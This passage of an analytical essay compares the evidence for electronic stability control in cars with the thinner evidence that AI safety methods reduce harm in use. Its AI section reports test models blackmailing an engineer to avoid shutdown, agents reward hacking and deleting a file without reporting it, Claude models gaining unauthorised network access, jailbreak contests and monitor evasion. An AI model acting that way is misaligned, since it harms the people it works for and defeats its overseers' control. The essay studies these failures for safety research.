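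The early adopters had reasons to expect a benefit, from track tests and from forecasts like the one by Sferco and colleagues. But ABS had once looked promising on the same grounds. Most new cars in Germany had ESC in 2002, but no one could have told from that whether it would turn out like the seat belt or like ABS.

Mercedes-Benz also needed to repair its reputation after the A-Class tipped over, and both companies sold cars partly on their engineering. A few hundred dollars of extra equipment adds proportionally little to the price of an expensive car, and an impressive new system helps to justify that price. These reasons for fitting the system would apply even if it didn't reduce crashes, as long as buyers found it plausible.

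If the measured benefit of ESC had become the main reason for fitting it after 2003, the differences between countries should have shrunk quickly. The next table shows the share of new cars with ESC in seven European countries, none of which required it yet. Most of the figures for the five large markets come from Bosch, as reported by The Auto Channel and by Tyrepress in *2005 is the Year of ESP* (2005) and *Proportion of ESP Equipped Vehicles Grows ‘Significantly’ in Europe* (2009).

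| Country | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 64% (2004) | 79% (2007) |
| France | 39% (2004), 46% (2007) | 42% (2008) |
| Italy | 35% (2006) | 51% (2008) |
| Spain | 50% (2006) | 57% (2007) |
| United Kingdom | 48% (2007) | 56% (2008) |
| Denmark | 30% (2003) | 90% (2008) |
| Sweden | 15% (2003) | 98% (late 2008) |

France fits the claim least well. Its share of new cars with ESC fell by four percentage points in 2008, when the evidence for ESC was stronger than ever. The share fell because French drivers bought more small cars that year, and only about one in five small or mini cars in Europe's five largest markets had ESC. Buyers of cheap cars were less likely to get the system because of its price, even though no study had found that it helped them less.

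Euro NCAP crash-tests new cars in Europe and gives them star ratings. Its *ESC Fitment Survey 2008* (2008) found "huge differences" between EU countries in how widely carmakers offered ESC. Carmakers often made ESC standard on a model in one country and optional on the same model in another, a common pricing practice that crash data can't justify.

### Sweden, Denmark and Finland

Sweden is the best example of ESC spreading without a law requiring it. Efforts to promote ESC began there in mid-2003, when about 15% of new cars had it. Four years later, the share was over 90%.

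The campaign began in the same year as the first Swedish crash study, and some of the same people were involved in both. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall, who worked on that study, were at the Swedish Road Administration, the government agency responsible for road safety. Tingvall also chaired Euro NCAP. Anders Kullgren worked on car safety at Folksam, one of the country's largest insurers, and was the main supervisor of the thesis in which Lie later presented the crash results. In 2006 the researchers recommended ESC on all new cars.

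In Sweden, measurement led directly to adoption because the people who measured the system's effect could also change the market. This also means that the second Swedish study, in 2006, came from people who were already campaigning for the system. Their results fit those from other countries, so the campaigning is no reason to dismiss them, but anyone reading only the Swedish work should know about it.

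The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels campaign group, describes how the campaign worked in *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009). Companies and public bodies buy a large proportion of new cars in Europe, so the Swedish Road Administration, which was among ETSC's funders, started with its own travel policy. Any car its staff rented, even for a day, needed ESC, a five-star Euro NCAP rating for occupant protection, and a seat belt reminder for the driver. Rentals of more than six months also needed an alcohol interlock, which stops a drunk driver from starting the car.

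Other public bodies and private companies then adopted the same list. Hertz, Avis and Europcar began upgrading their whole fleets so that they could offer every customer a car the agency recommended. A rental company has little reason to keep one kind of car for civil servants and another for everybody else, and an importer that sells to rental companies is in much the same position.

Folksam also put pressure on the market through its reports on the safety of car models, which it had published since 1984. By November 2007 it listed a car as safe only if the car had ESC, whiplash protection, and a good record in either real crashes or Euro NCAP's tests. *Vehicle safety* (Lie, 2009), a set of slides for other governments, summarizes the purchasing part of the method as "Be the market".

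These descriptions date from 2007 to 2009, after most of the increase had happened. They are good evidence of the kinds of pressure involved, but they can't show how much each contributed. Sweden also has icy roads, two domestic carmakers that used safety as a selling point, and buyers who prefer large cars.

In Denmark, the incentive seems to have mattered at least as much as the evidence. The country had one of the highest car registration taxes in Europe, and in 2003 it introduced a tax deduction for ESC. The share of new cars with ESC rose from 30% that year to 90% in 2008. Jesper Sølund of the Danish Road Safety Council told ETSC he was convinced that the tax system had strongly influenced buyers. But a tax break increases sales of a device whether or not it saves lives, and Denmark also left ABS untaxed, although ABS had almost no effect on deaths.

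Finland had the same winters as Sweden and access to the same studies, but no comparable jump in ESC fitting. Luoma and Peltola (2016), in *Ajonvakautusjärjestelmän yleistyminen Suomessa* ("The spread of electronic stability control in Finland"), asked car importers when ESC became standard on each model and matched the answers to the vehicle register. The share of new cars with standard ESC rose almost linearly from 1998 until it reached 100%, with no visible change in pace after 2003.

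By autumn 2014, cars with standard ESC accounted for 59–66% of the distance driven in Finland. Rizzi cites an estimate of 85% for Sweden in 2015. Part of the gap comes from the extra year and from the age of Finland's cars, which averaged about ten years. The Finnish figure also leaves out cars whose buyers paid extra for ESC. Still, a gap of about 20 percentage points is roughly what we would expect if one country had spent four years promoting ESC in new cars and its neighbour had left adoption to the market.

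### The American rule

Crash studies had their clearest influence on regulation. In 2005, when Dang's and Farmer's first results were less than a year old, Congress ordered NHTSA to set performance criteria for reducing rollovers "consistent with stability enhancing technologies". Congress required a proposal by October 2006 and a final rule by April 2009, and NHTSA issued the final rule two years early.

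In the final rule, NHTSA forecast that ESC would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. (The proposal had put the upper figure at 10,300.) The agency counted 28,252 light-vehicle occupants killed each year in crashes that ESC might affect, so the forecast amounts to a reduction of 19% to 34% in those deaths. That range is about as wide as the gap between Dang's and Farmer's estimates of the reduction in all fatal crashes.

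In hindsight, the lower end of the range looks more realistic. Based on NHTSA's figures, about 11,700 people would have died in single-vehicle crashes in 2015 without ESC. If ESC prevented 45% of those deaths, it would save about 5,300 lives a year.

The rule would account for only part of this, because carmakers were going to fit many of the systems anyway. In April 2006 NHTSA asked seven manufacturers for their plans. From the replies it calculated that 71% of light vehicles would have ESC by model year 2011 without a rule, and almost 93% would have ABS. It credited the proposed rule with the rest, between 1,536 and 2,211 lives saved a year.

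Those plans also explain why the average cost was so low. The rule would add ESC to the remaining 29% of vehicles, at $111 each, and ABS to the remaining 7%, at $368 each:

0.29 × $111 + 0.07 × $368 ≈ $58 per vehicle

The average cost was about $90 per car and about $29 per light truck. At 17 million new vehicles a year, the total came to about $985 million.

NHTSA then subtracted the savings in property damage and traffic delays from the cost, and divided the result by the number of "equivalent lives" saved, which counts injuries as fractions of a death. The table compares this figure with those for some of NHTSA's other rules.

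| Requirement | Cost per equivalent life saved |
|---|---|
| ESC (future benefits discounted at 3% a year) | $0.19–0.32 million |
| ESC (discounted at 7% a year) | $0.27–0.43 million |
| Better head restraints | $2.61 million |
| Shoulder belts for centre seats | $3.39–5.92 million |
| Advanced airbags | $1.9–9.0 million |
| Stronger fuel systems | $1.96–5.13 million |

The rule would have been worth its cost even if ESC had been much less effective than NHTSA thought. Dividing the $985 million cost by the number of lives saved, and ignoring the injuries, property damage and delays avoided, gives $0.45–0.64 million per life. If ESC were only a third as effective, the figure would be $1.3–1.9 million, still less than for the head restraints. The dispute about whether the early studies exaggerated the benefit is therefore a weak argument against the rule. The rule would have been a bad bargain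 only if ESC's effect had been close to zero, as the effect of ABS on deaths had turned out to be.

NHTSA argued that a mandate was needed even though carmakers were already fitting ESC voluntarily, because the system was relatively expensive and they would leave it off many vehicles unless they had to fit it. The table of fitting rates supports this for cars. But the 71% in manufacturers' plans is an unreliable baseline, because they drew up those plans after Congress had ordered a rule, and some of them were probably preparing for it. If so, regulation had a larger effect than NHTSA's figure suggests.

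NHTSA also calculated the figures for cars separately. The combined figures could have made the requirement for cars look better than it was, because ESC was cheap to add to light trucks and very effective in them. For cars alone, NHTSA estimated 956 lives saved a year, at $0.35 million per equivalent life with the 3% discount rate. That cost was higher than the combined figure but far below the cost of the other rules.

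Drivers sometimes have good reason to turn ESC off, for example when a car is stuck in sand or gravel. The proposal allowed an off switch as long as the system came back on every time the driver restarted the car. Small manufacturers, with fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year, had to meet the final deadline but not the interim targets.

NHTSA left roll stability control optional because the agency decided there wasn't enough data to judge whether the function worked. Some sport utility vehicles had this function in addition to ESC, and it acts when the vehicle is about to tip. It sounds like an obvious improvement, given how many lives ESC saved by preventing rollovers.

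The timetable mattered more than any of these points. NHTSA first proposed that each manufacturer fit ESC to 30% of its vehicles in model year 2009, 60% in 2010 and 90% in 2011. But 47% of vehicles already had ESC in model year 2008, so a 30% target would have affected only the slowest companies. The final rule raised the targets to 55%, 75% and 95%.

NHTSA's different treatment of ABS and ESC is the strongest evidence that crash data mattered to the regulator. It shelved an ABS requirement when the data showed no net saving in lives, and it required ESC when the data showed a large one. Buyers and carmakers did not favour the system with the better crash data. Most new American cars had ABS from 1994 on, even though no rule required it, while only 25% of new cars had ESC in 2008, when several studies already supported it.

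### Star ratings and mandates elsewhere

In Europe, ratings put pressure on carmakers before the law did. From 2009 Euro NCAP included ESC in its overall star rating. Michiel van Ratingen, its secretary general, told ETSC that a car could not get five stars unless ESC was standard on most of the versions sold. The first six cars tested under the new system included the Mitsubishi Lancer and the Subaru Impreza, which came in versions without ESC in some countries. After the assessment, both companies promised to change this. They had presumably known about the crash studies for years, so the ratings seem to have prompted the promises.

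SWOV reports that the European Parliament voted for the EU mandate in March 2009. ETSC cited a forecast that it would save 2,000 to 2,500 lives a year. By the time of the vote, almost every new car in Sweden had ESC, so the law mainly affected small cars and the countries where buyers had not been choosing it.

Australia required ESC on all new passenger cars from late 2013. According to Carsales' *Stability control celebrates its birthday*, the national government acted after the state of Victoria introduced its own requirement. The national requirement came nine years after the first American results and six years after Scully and Newstead's Australasian study, which used Australian police records.

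Many countries took longer to require ESC. The United Nations has a technical regulation on ESC that any country can apply, and in 2017 the General Assembly adopted road safety targets that include ESC on all vehicles by 2030. But a study written before 2020 by Global NCAP, a charity that promotes car safety ratings, found that only 13 of the G20 economies applied the regulation. China, the world's largest producer of passenger cars, had no requirement, and neither did India. Global NCAP estimated that requiring ESC across the G20 from 2020 could save about 42,000 lives by 2030.

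These governments had access to every study that NHTSA and the EU had used. They may have had good reasons to hesitate. The studies came from rich countries, and pedestrians and motorcyclists, whom ESC in cars does little to protect, make up a larger share of road deaths in India. A few hundred dollars is also a bigger part of the price of a cheap car. But China exports cars to countries that require ESC, so its manufacturers knew how to fit it. Even with good evidence from abroad, a mandate needs a government that is willing to impose the cost.

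### What fitting rates can show

The history supports a weaker claim than the one at the start of this section. The measured benefit of ESC strongly influenced the American rule and the Swedish campaign, and through them what carmakers fitted. It had much less influence on buyers, who mostly got ESC because of the kind of car they bought or the country they lived in. Carmakers fitted the first several million systems before anyone had measured a benefit.

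For this reason, a high fitting rate is weak evidence that a device works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all new safety devices work and that 80% of those reach most new cars within fifteen years. Suppose 60% of the devices that don't work also become that common, because they are well marketed or sound sensible. Out of 100 devices, 40 effective ones and 30 ineffective ones would become common. Learning that a device is common would then raise the chance that it works from 50% to 57%. ABS and ESC both became common, so the shares of effective and ineffective devices that become common can't be as far apart as people tend to assume.

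Fitting rates become useful once we have a separate estimate of effectiveness, but the rate we need is the share of all vehicles on the road, not the share of new ones. About 81% of new American vehicles had ESC in model year 2010, but NHTSA calculated that only 17.6% of vehicles on the road did. In the Netherlands, where the EU rule had covered all new cars since 2014, only an estimated 57% of cars had ESC in 2020, according to SWOV.

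The share of driving done in cars with ESC is a better measure than the share of cars that have it, because people drive newer cars farther. In autumn 2014, 40–46% of cars in Finland had standard ESC, but when Luoma and Peltola weighted each model by odometer readings from annual inspections, they found that these cars did 59–66% of the driving. The difference affects estimates of lives saved. Luoma and Peltola describe an earlier calculation by Öörni, who had no data on fitting and assumed that 33% of Finnish cars had ESC in 2013. Öörni combined this with a forecast that ESC on every car would reduce road deaths by 23%, and concluded that it had prevented about 8% of them. Applying the same forecast to the 2014 share of driving gives 14–15%.

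Better data on ESC fitting nearly doubled the estimate, but the 23% figure remained as uncertain as before. Experts had produced it by reasoning through how ESC might affect safety and applying the result to Finnish accident data. Both calculations assume that ESC works, as do NHTSA's estimates of lives saved and the claim, repeated by Carsales on the system's 25th anniversary, that ESC has saved more than 15,000 lives in Europe.

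Fitting rates can help measure ESC's effectiveness only when something other than drivers' own caution changes them. Sweden's campaign changed them in this way by getting ESC into rental cars, company cars and eventually almost every new car within four years, while Finland's rate rose at its usual pace. The two countries would therefore be a good pair for comparing national crash trends from about 2005.

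## Evidence that AI safety methods reduce harm in use

AI developers use many safety methods, and most of the published evidence for them comes from tests comparable to the simulator and track tests of ESC. A few estimates compare how often an AI system gave harmful responses to real users before and after a change. No published study appears to have measured whether an AI safety method reduces injuries, deaths or financial losses.

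| Kind of evidence | ESC | AI safety methods |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled tests with and without the method | Simulator and track tests | Many, mostly by the developers themselves |
| Harmful responses in real use, before and after | No equivalent | A few developers' estimates |
| Harm in real use, compared with the amount of use | Crash comparisons and rates per registered car | Apparently none |
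| National trends | Road deaths since 1991 | Apparently none |
| Outside review | Reviewers of NHTSA's study, and independent research teams | Reviews of developers' risk reports, with limited access or heavy redaction |

### Training against a test

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests in which AI models from several developers faced invented ethical dilemmas. In one test, a model processed a company's emails, which showed that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him.

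Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate for each set of training data. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
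|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

A fall from 22% to 1% is a relative reduction of about 95%, larger than the 88% reduction in losses of control in the Iowa simulator. The experiment also isolates the effect of the change better than any field study of ESC, because the researchers started from the same model each time and changed only the training data. In a field study, cars with ESC may also have more careful buyers or redesigned suspensions.

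But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, in which another AI system probes the model for many kinds of bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The ESC equivalent would be a system tuned so closely to the sine-with-dwell manoeuvre that it passed NHTSA's test but did little to keep a car under control on a wet bend.

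Training on the advice conversations worked better, even though they are quite unlike the test, because in them the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on them also had the best overall score on an older version of the audit. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no added data.

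Another method was to train on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In smaller models, the improvement lasted through a later stage of training, where a developer might expect it to wear off. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also trained models on documents about how the models should behave, before the usual safety training, and substantially reduced the same kind of misbehaviour. Two models with identical safety training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

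These results are good evidence that some training carries over from one test to another, but weaker evidence that it reduces harm in use. Anthropic designed the training, the scenarios and the audits, and Kutasov and colleagues list replication by other laboratories among the evidence still missing. The measured rate of misbehavior also depends on details that should not matter. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

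Anthropic's released models show how hard it is to apply the results of such experiments to a product. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic then stopped using those scenarios and applied the broader methods to every model from Claude Opus 4.5 on. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original test. But Anthropic had also changed other training data, tasks and rewards by then, so comparing Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 can't show how much the broader methods contributed. Page and Cuny had the same difficulty with the Renault Laguna, which gained ESC and emergency brake assist in the same redesign.

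Improving a test score is also getting easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models, working on one kind of failure at a time. It improved scores on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for all ten kinds it tried, including privacy violations, without making the models less capable.

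This is useful if the benchmarks represent the failures well. But if a system can raise almost any score on request, the scores are less informative, because a developer could improve them without improving much else. Given the experience with Sonnet 4.5, results on tests that the search never used should count for much more.

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested a simpler method, telling the model not to cheat. The test used AI agents, which carry out tasks by running software instead of only answering questions. Agents sometimes pass a task's checks without doing the task, for example by altering the checks. Researchers call this reward hacking. Efroni planted detectable shortcuts in a standard set of coding tasks, so a program can tell for certain whether an agent took one. The instructions varied in how much they revealed about the shortcut, so the results can show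 whether a warning works only on the kinds of cheating it describes or also on kinds its writer didn't think of.

### Comparisons between models

The largest independent tests compare models instead of safety methods. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, has results for 78 models on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which avoids one of the main doubts about developers' own tests.

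Gray Swan's reward hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

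This large gap shows that cheating is not inevitable, and it could help a customer choose a model. But it is weak evidence about any particular safety method, because the two models differ in size, training data, safety training and much else. For the same reason, comparing the death rates of a Volvo and a cheap sports car would not show the effect of ESC.

Models from the same company can differ a lot too. Gray Swan's reports on two Gemini 4 models, dated six days apart, give cheating rates of 18.6% for Hydrogen and 8.0% for Neon. Google DeepMind might have used a better safety method for Neon, or Neon might have been more capable and had less need to cheat. Separating these explanations would require testing the same model with and without the method, as NHTSA's engineers did when they switched ESC off. That test needs versions of the model from before and after safety training, which usually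 only the developer has.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also compared how often models try to cheat on its tests. AISI used another AI model to read each agent's reasoning and actions and label any cheating. It checked this monitor against examples that people had found by hand, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. AISI accounts for measurement error more carefully than most developers do, but the comparison is again between models.

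Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack AI systems. In a contest in November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model's safeguards ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 45% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some requests may never succeed, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

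### Harmful responses in live traffic

OpenAI has published one of the few before-and-after estimates from real use. On 3 October 2025 it updated the default model in ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the updated GPT-5 with the 15 August version.

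OpenAI measured the change in three ways. It estimated how often responses in live traffic fell short of its guidelines. It ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. It also had psychiatrists and psychologists rate about 1,800 responses. The table gives the reduction in unsatisfactory responses by each measure.

| Subject of conversation | Live traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against the older GPT-4o |
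|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 89% (from 73% of responses to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

All nine figures are reductions, and the live estimates are large. Changing the default model also avoids much of the self-selection that affected ESC studies, because users got the new version without asking for it, like people who bought a car model just after ESC became standard on it. The two versions were only seven weeks apart.

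But OpenAI gives the least detail about the live estimates, which are the most relevant to actual use. It gives no sample size or margin of error for them, does not explain how it sampled the conversations or who or what graded them, and mentions no outside check. The clinicians' ratings have sample sizes of 507 to 677, but they use a different baseline, so they can't confirm the 65%.

The conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 80 of those 100 and wrongly flagged one in every thousand other messages would flag about 1,000 harmless messages along with the 80 real ones. The harmless messages need not distort the percentage reduction much, provided both versions of the model answer them well.

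The 20 messages the detector misses are a bigger concern. They are probably the subtle ones, and the model may miss the same signs. If so, the estimate would leave out the conversations in which the update helped least.

Another problem is how OpenAI defined a good response. It wrote detailed guides to desired behaviour and used them both to train the model and to track its performance, so some of the measured progress is the model getting better at following the guides. The Iowa researchers' algorithm for detecting loss of control had a similar weakness, because it relied on the same quantities that ESC controls.

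The clinicians are a partial safeguard against this, since they judged the responses themselves. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, but this probably doesn't undermine the result, because random errors in judgment make an improvement look smaller than it is. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time, and a true fall in bad responses from 40% to 10% would appear as a fall from 43% to 22%. The measured reduction would be about 49% instead of 75%.

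The figures from live use also can't be credited to the model's training alone. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model". Another developer would want to know which change to copy, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether ChatGPT improved.

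### Harmful responses and harm to people

Even a perfect count of bad responses would not measure harm. OpenAI measured what ChatGPT wrote, and its report has no data on what users did afterwards. Roughly 1,500 in every million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. We don't know how many of them later hurt themselves, or whether better responses would have reduced that number.

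The reduction in harm could be much smaller than the reduction in bad responses, or larger. OpenAI counts every response that does not "fully comply" with its guidelines, which presumably includes minor faults. Suppose 5 in every 100 such responses are dangerous and the rest are clumsy. An update could achieve the same 65% reduction by fixing 65 of the clumsy ones, which would prevent no harm, or by fixing the dangerous ones first, which could prevent nearly all of it. Losses of control in cars also often end harmlessly, but ESC researchers could use crash records to measure harm.

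Blocked requests are another indirect measure. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. He listed its biological safeguards among the steps that had cost the company commercially.

If the attempts were real, the filters stopped some of the requests they were meant to stop. But the number of blocked requests doesn't measure how much harm the filters prevented, because some of the people who sent them may have been curious or incompetent, and others may have found the same information elsewhere. A count of ESC activations would have the same flaw, since many drivers would have recovered from the skid anyway.

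### Incident reports

Crash records made the ESC studies possible, and reports of AI incidents might do the same for studies of AI safety methods. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified user reports of AI agents misbehaving, taken from public posts on sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. An AI model sorted the reports into categories. It rated 41% of the incidents as doing no real damage and 3.4% (121 reports) as severe.

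A collection like this shows what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed. If reports rose by 50% in a year in which use quadrupled, reports per task would fall by more than 60%, but someone looking only at the count would think agents had become less safe. People's willingness to report also changes. They may stop posting about small failures once they are used to them, or post more after a famous case.

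*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller collection by the evaluation organisation METR, draws partly on METR's own tests. In 25 of the cases, agents both went beyond their instructions and deceived someone. In five, they took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But a case in which an agent erased evidence would be less likely to be included, so the absence of such cases only weakly suggests that agents never do this.

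Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides a count with a known denominator. It describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in tests it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other work, using an automated first stage that picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

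Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they are based on almost the same incidents. The larger search makes undiscovered cases less likely. But the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of those 481 million transcripts, so the smaller group is a better guide to the risk in hacking tests. Neither rate applies to customers. The models in these tests also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the incidents can't show whether those safeguards work.

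New state laws will produce official reports of AI safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the trade news site The Paypers.

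The California definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to dangers such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and doesn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. The definition would exclude most of the harm discussed in this section, including a bad response to a suicidal user. It would probably also exclude Anthropic's four hacking incidents.

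From 2027 the California office is to publish anonymized, aggregated summaries each year. These should be useful as a warning system, since even one report of a model evading its monitors would be important. They will be much less useful for judging safety methods, because the totals will probably be very small and, without developers' names, readers can't match incidents to the methods each developer used. Neither law's incident reports will show how much people used each model. FARS, by comparison, records the make and model of every vehicle in a fatal crash, and Farmer could look up how many of each were registered.

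### What outside reviewers concluded

When nobody can measure harm directly, a developer can still argue that the risk is low and let outsiders examine the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that conflict with what people want, a problem known as misalignment. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harmful things covertly. Later claims concern how the models behave and whether monitoring would stop them. Anthropic is noticeably less confident about monitoring. It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had serious hidden misalignment in all settings.

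Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or safety training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

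A low level of risk is easy to mistake for evidence that safety methods work. A car that can't exceed 20 miles per hour will have few fatal skids with or without ESC, so we could infer very little from its good record about its safety with a more powerful engine. AI models are becoming more capable every few months, so a judgement that rests on their limits may soon be out of date, even if it was right in August.

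Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers made small changes to the wording and method but kept their conclusions.

METR got much more access for a second assessment, which looked at how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

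Outside readers can check this conclusion only in part. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also found that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the ESC research, af Wåhlberg and Dorn could go back to published crash counts and dispute how Dang and Farmer had interpreted them, but a critic who thinks METR misread Anthropic's data can't recheck the evidence that was removed.

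### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis are an AI system for which researchers have measured harm in use. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compares the taxis' crashes per mile driven with no human driver to the rate for human drivers in the same areas. It covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

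Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. The study uses real crashes over a known amount of driving, so it avoids most of the problems described above.

The comparison still has weaknesses. Waymo employees wrote the study. Companies must report crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA, while many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so the researchers had to estimate how many went unreported. They also had to allow for where the taxis drive, since driving in central San Francisco is riskier per mile than driving in a quiet suburb. Errors in these adjustments would have to be large to erase reductions of 85% or more. The study could not show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths, because it covered only 56.7 million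 miles. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so at the national average we would expect fewer than one death over that distance.

The result also applies to the system as a whole. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, who may be tired, drunk or distracted, rather than with the same cars lacking one safety feature. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that this AI system causes less harm than the drivers it replaces, but other developers can't use it to determine which of Waymo's safety methods are worth copying.

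## What a comparable field study of an AI safety method would need

To learn whether a particular AI safety method works, researchers would have to compare the same AI system in ordinary use with and without that method. They have already used most of the necessary techniques for other purposes.

Suppose an AI company sells access to its model to thousands of businesses and has built a filter that blocks requests to write scam messages. The ESC studies suggest how the company could find out whether the filter prevents scams.

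### Predictions and outcomes

The researchers should register their predictions before seeing any data. The ESC results were convincing partly because the largest reductions were in the crashes engineers expected ESC to prevent. For the filter, researchers might predict a large fall in scam emails, a smaller fall in those written in languages that were rare in its training data, and no change in scams that use cloned voices. If voice scams fell as much as scam emails, something other than the filter would probably be the cause.

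AI companies can make predictions of this kind. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, registered the forecasts, and checked them after release. To make the forecasts, OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the older model's answer, and had the new model write another. It also made forecasts in hindsight for earlier GPT-5 models. Across all these models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were much larger. With a typical error, a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might get a forecast of 15 in 100,000.

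OpenAI forecast the behaviour of whole models, but a company could also forecast the effect of a single filter. It would register the difference it expects, then replay the same conversations with the filter on and off. Researchers have little outside pressure to preregister, since machine-learning conferences don't require it, according to *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025).

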